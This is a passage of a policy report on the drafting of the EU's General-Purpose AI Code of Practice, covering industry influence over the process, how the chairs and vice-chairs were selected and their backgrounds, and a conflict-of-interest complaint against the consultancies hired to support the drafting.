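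Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Developers were outnumbered, since only about 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were invited as providers. But the Plenary did not decide anything by vote. Influence depended on whether the chairs listened, and an hour of direct conversation with them was probably more effective than many written comments. Large companies also had policy teams to read each draft, while a civil society group often relied on one or two people.

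It is harder to establish whether the workshops changed the Code. The campaigners' best example is that the third draft removed discrimination from the required risks, a change Google and Microsoft had both argued for in identical wording. But the companies made that argument in confidential papers to member states, which they could have sent without any workshops. The chairs also gave their own legal reasons for the change. The example shows that the companies coordinated and that the outcome suited them, but it does not show that special access to the chairs caused the change.

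Reporters Without Borders had already withdrawn on 2 April, citing missing safeguards for the right to information and "the tech industry's overwhelming influence in the ..." (Agence Europe, *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*). Other groups stayed, some uneasily. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but feared the text would be even weaker if they left. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants acknowledged the chairs' efforts but objected directly to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen about the third draft's list of risks.

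The complaints grew stronger in the last months, when most participants no longer had a draft to comment on. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The providers had their final workshop two days later.

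## How the chair and vice-chairs were chosen, and who they are

All the comments, polls and workshops fed into the work of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs. In the call, the European AI Office described their main task as synthesising participants' submissions, moderating the discussions and helping to deliver a good text efficiently. They would also set agendas and monitor and report on progress. In practice they wrote the Code, and the European Commission credited the first draft to them. They had 21 days between the deadline for comments on that draft and the publication of the next one to deal with 354 written submissions, or about 17 a day.

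Chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid volunteers, and only academics and other independent experts were eligible. They had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods, and the drafting eventually ran until July. Because they received no fee, they did not depend on the Commission for income. But the job was feasible mainly for people with a salary or savings from elsewhere, which made it more important to know about their other interests.

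### The selection criteria

Candidates applied on the same form as ordinary participants and added a CV. The AI Office said it would consider their expertise, their ability to do the job and their independence.

Candidates could show expertise through publications, academic posts, research projects or professional experience. The expertise had to relate to "any of the four Working Groups", so the call did not strictly require the chair of Working Group 2 to specialise in risk assessment. Ability meant experience with similar work, such as moderating large discussions or combining comments from people who disagree.

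The written independence requirements were strict. Chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to act in the public interest. Candidates also had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the Code. For example, a professor whose laboratory received free computing time from a provider would have had to declare it, and the AI Office would then have decided whether it disqualified her. The call set no threshold for such cases, and no waiting period for people who had recently worked for a provider.

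The Commission described the criteria somewhat differently when it announced the appointments on 30 September 2024. According to the text reprinted by IEU Monitoring, it had prioritised expertise and independence and sought geographical diversity and gender balance. The call had not listed nationality or gender as criteria, though both were to be expected in an EU appointment. The announcement left out the ability to run a large process.

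### Why the choice was hard to correct later

In the dispute over energy records that led to the Ombudswoman's inquiry, the Commission said it could reject the experts' finished text but not amend it. The complainant, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Code's exception for missing data made the Act's duty unenforceable, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*. According to the European Ombudsman, he had first suggested that the Commission amend the Code.

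The Ombudswoman opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026) and asked for a first meeting by 20 March. The inquiry was still open that spring, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

The energy rules were in Working Group 1's area, but the Commission's argument applies equally to the list of systemic risks. If the argument is right, the Commission could have corrected a mistake in that list only by rejecting the entire Code, about three weeks before the Act's duties took effect. The appointments were therefore one of its best opportunities to influence the result, though the AI Office also followed the drafting closely and could object before publication.

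### The debate before the appointments

A few weeks before the announcement, Zenner and Kutterer made the most detailed public case for how to choose the chairs and vice-chairs. They wanted the AI Office to select on merit, by which they meant strong expertise on general-purpose models and experience running committees at European or international level. They assumed there would be eight posts, and perhaps a ninth for a coordinator.

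Zenner and Kutterer also urged the AI Office to appoint a significant number of well-known experts from outside the EU. Many leading specialists in AI safety worked elsewhere, and several had expressed interest. They thought these appointments would make the Code more legitimate and easier for foreign companies to accept. They acknowledged the counterargument that the Code should reflect EU values and needed strong EU representation.

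The AI Office had strong reason to look abroad for Working Group 2's chair and vice-chairs, because testing advanced models was a new field and few people had experience in it. Many of those people had learned the work inside companies that the Code would cover, so the AI Office could not easily find someone with both the most practical expertise and the greatest distance from industry.

In September, three members of the European Parliament, Axel Voss (conservative), Svenja Hahn (liberal) and Kim van Sparrentak (Green), submitted a written question asking how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate Code in so little time. Zenner ran Voss's office, so the article and the question were probably connected. Earlier that year, the same three members had asked about the choice of the AI Office's head in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*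 (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024). They wanted an international expert with a proven record.

The appointments were late by then. Zenner and Kutterer had expected them in mid-September. On 24 September, six days before the kick-off, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. Thierry Breton, who had promised the open call, had resigned as commissioner the week before.

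The Commission named the 13 experts on the day of the kick-off. Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* reports that it had not yet answered the lawmakers. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists a question titled "Appointment of Chairs and Vice-Chairs" and dated 5 December 2024 in its *Written questions of Svenja HAHN*. The ten-week gap may mean that the Parliament was slow to register the question or that Hahn asked again. No answer has been found. Even a prompt reply in December would have come after the first draft, too late to affect the choice.

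The AI Office gave participants slides summarising the applications and the selection process. In its public announcement, however, the Commission did not say how many people had applied, and it explained its reasoning only for the co-chairs of Working Group 1, whose knowledge of copyright law and AI transparency it considered complementary.

### The thirteen experts

Working Group 2 went to Matthias Samwald, an Austrian, as chair, with Marta Ziosi from Italy and Alexander Zacherl from Germany as vice-chairs. These were the other ten:

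| Group | Expert and role | Nationality | Background given by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | Spanish | AI researcher, director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | German | Professor of copyright law, Frankfurt |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | US | Researcher on the social impact of AI models, Stanford |
| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | French | Law professor, Ottawa |
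| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Canadian | Deep learning pioneer, Montréal |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Italian and German | Head of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit |
| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Canadian | Doctoral researcher at Cambridge, co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute |
| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Dutch | Former member of the European Parliament, fellow at Stanford |
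| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Swedish | Researcher on AI regulation |
| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | German | Doctoral researcher on technical AI governance, Stanford |

The 13 held nine nationalities between them. There were four Germans, two Italians, two Canadians and one person each from Austria, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United States, with Privitera counted under both of his nationalities. Ten were EU citizens, but none came from a country that had joined the EU after 1995, so there was no one from central and eastern Europe. Five of the 13 were women, including two of the five chairs and co-chairs.

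The group was more international than its members' nationalities suggest. Castets-Renard taught in Canada, Schaake and Reuel worked at Stanford, and Ziosi was at Oxford. The Commission could point to a large majority of EU citizens and still draw on the North American and British institutions where much of the research took place. Zenner and Kutterer had asked for both EU representation and international names, and this was close to the result they wanted. However, the best-known appointee, Bengio, led the group on safeguards, not the one on assessing risks.

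### Matthias Samwald

Samwald is an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, where he studies how AI can speed up biomedical research and improve health care. According to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald helps shape the world's first practice guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2024), he also works on large language models, the evaluation of AI systems and AI governance. He helped start U-PGx, a €15 million project on personalised medicine.

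His work on evaluation was directly relevant to Working Group 2. His medical research was less relevant, although someone who uses AI to speed up biology should be well placed to understand how it might help people misuse biology. His experience with a large research project was some evidence that he could coordinate many people, but that is different from moderating a dispute between companies and campaigners over what the law should require.

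In the university's profile, Samwald named large-scale disinformation and the control of autonomous AI systems as examples of systemic risk. He acknowledged the criticism that the EU regulates too much, but argued that workable rules could help both innovation and safety. He said companies would benefit from a single framework instead of rules that differ from state to state, as in the US. He therefore took the job as a supporter of regulation who also wanted European companies to build advanced AI.

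The university called him "co-chair" of the group, but the Commission listed him as the only chair and used "co-chair" only for Oliver and Peukert in Working Group 1. The university probably meant that he shared the leadership with his two vice-chairs.

After the Code came out, MedUni Vienna (2025) credited Samwald with a leading part in its Safety and Security chapter. He said his next challenge was to "massively accelerate" the development of safe advanced AI in Europe. In June 2026 he joined the AI Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Commission and national authorities. Its work includes identifying systemic risks and developing ways to evaluate models (MedUni Vienna, *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel*, 2026). Working Group 2 covered much the same subjects. His knowledge of the reasons behind the rules should be useful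 to the panel, but he may be asked to advise on weaknesses in a text he helped to write.

### Marta Ziosi

When she was appointed, Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she studied standards for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. A standard has to turn a general aim, such as "test the model thoroughly", into steps that a company can follow and an outsider can check. The Code, which the group was helping to draft, had to do the same until formal standards existed.

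She had written her doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she worked on algorithmic bias, the tendency of automated systems to treat some groups unfairly. She also took part in projects on fairness and standards for large language models, and founded AI for People, a non-profit that promotes using technology for the public good. Of the three, she had the clearest background in harms to rights and society.

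It is therefore striking that the third draft removed discrimination from the risks that every provider must assess. At least one of the group's leaders knew the subject, so a lack of expertise does not explain the change. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the groups on systemic risk presented the draft jointly. Their individual views are not public, so it is unclear whether Ziosi supported the change or the others overruled her.

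### Alexander Zacherl

Zacherl, an independent systems designer, had the most practical experience of testing models. He was at the UK AI Safety Institute when the British government set it up, and helped build its technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems. These evaluations test what a model can do over many steps with little human help, and they matter for two of the risks on the Code's list, cyber offence and loss of control.

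Before that, he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on simulated environments in which several AI systems learned by trial and error, alongside one another or with people. Building simulations for training and for testing requires similar skills, because in both cases the designer has to make the task realistic and prevent the system from succeeding by an unintended shortcut.

Zacherl's career also shows why it was hard to combine practical expertise with distance from industry. His former employer, Google, took part in the workshops as a provider and later signed the Code. But nothing suggests that he still had a stake in the company, and a former job alone is not a financial interest. His later work for a public institute had also given him experience of examining models from outside.

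### What the three covered and what they lacked

The three were well suited to setting out assessment measures. Zacherl had built evaluation teams, Samwald researched evaluation, and Ziosi knew how standards work. They were less prepared for the risk taxonomy. Ziosi had studied bias and Zacherl autonomous systems, but the Commission's biographies mention no specialist in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or in manipulation, though the group could draw on specialists in the Plenary.

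The lack of a lawyer was more serious. Both law professors among the 13 leaders were in Working Group 1, and the Commission did not introduce any of the nine leaders of the other groups as a lawyer. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament, and the AI Office could give legal advice, but the fiercest argument over the taxonomy, in March 2025, was about how to interpret the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A lawyer among the nine might have warned them earlier that the Act's negotiators would interpret it differently.

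The biographies also show little experience of running large public processes. Zacherl had built teams, Ziosi had founded an organisation and Samwald had helped start a research project, but none of this was much like moderating an online meeting of hundreds of people with opposing interests. The AI Office seems to have given more weight to expertise than to the ability criterion.

### The coordinating chair and the declarations of interests

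In the call, the AI Office said that one chair would take on "a central coordination role", keeping the drafts of all four groups consistent. The Commission did not assign that role in its September announcement, and no later appointment is known. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs may have shared it, or the AI Office may have done the work. A coordinator would have been useful, since the chairs said in the second draft that they had not had time to make all the parts fit together.

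The AI Office had said that it "might" publish the CVs and declarations of interests of the appointed chairs and vice-chairs. The Commission published short biographies, which list posts and achievements but no shareholdings, consultancy work or research funding. The declarations do not seem to have become public.

This does not mean that any of the 13 had a conflict of interest. The AI Office had their declarations and could check them, but the public had to trust the Office's judgement on the criterion that Zenner and Kutterer had considered crucial to the Code's credibility. Publishing 13 declarations would have taken little effort. It would also have protected the experts, because critics could then have argued about their actual interests instead of their former employers.

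### The complaint about the consultancies

The formal complaint about conflicts of interest concerned the contractors. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were due to take it to the European Ombudswoman on 4 June 2025. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected both firms.

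The Commission had awarded the work to a consortium under a 2022 framework contract, a general agreement under which it can order specific services. That contract required the contractor to take all necessary measures to prevent conflicts of interest. When the Commission requested bids for the work on the Code, it asked whether the bidders had a conflict. Its specifications also ruled out companies with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance".

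The dispute is about whether business ties to a provider count as such an interest. Corporate Europe Observatory cited earlier reporting that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients, and responded with evidence of partnerships. Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already supporting the AI Office, and was also a partner of Amazon's cloud business. Both accounts can be true, because a consultancy that helps French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools is paid by those companies but still benefits when Microsoft's products sell well.

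The campaigners also investigated the third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose corporate members included large technology companies. Corporate members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year and could give input on its research priorities. This is a weaker tie than Wavestone's, because many other organisations also paid to be members.

The campaigners could cite as precedent a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about giving policy-related contracts to companies with a vested interest in the market on which they advise. However, Christoph Demmke, the professor they consulted, thought the answer depended on facts that were not public, namely whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for a conflict itself.

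Neither the Commission nor its contractors supplied those facts. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and the Centre did not respond. The Commission had not answered the campaigners' follow-up questions either, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). No decision by the Ombudswoman on the complaint is known. Her 2026 inquiry concerned Lagodinsky's separate complaint about energy data.

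The campaigners did not accuse Samwald, Ziosi, Zacherl or the other experts of a conflict of interest. The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid and were not parties to the contract, and the AI Office had selected them under the separate independence test in the call. The complaint concerns them only indirectly, because the contractors reportedly summarised some of the comments that the chairs used.
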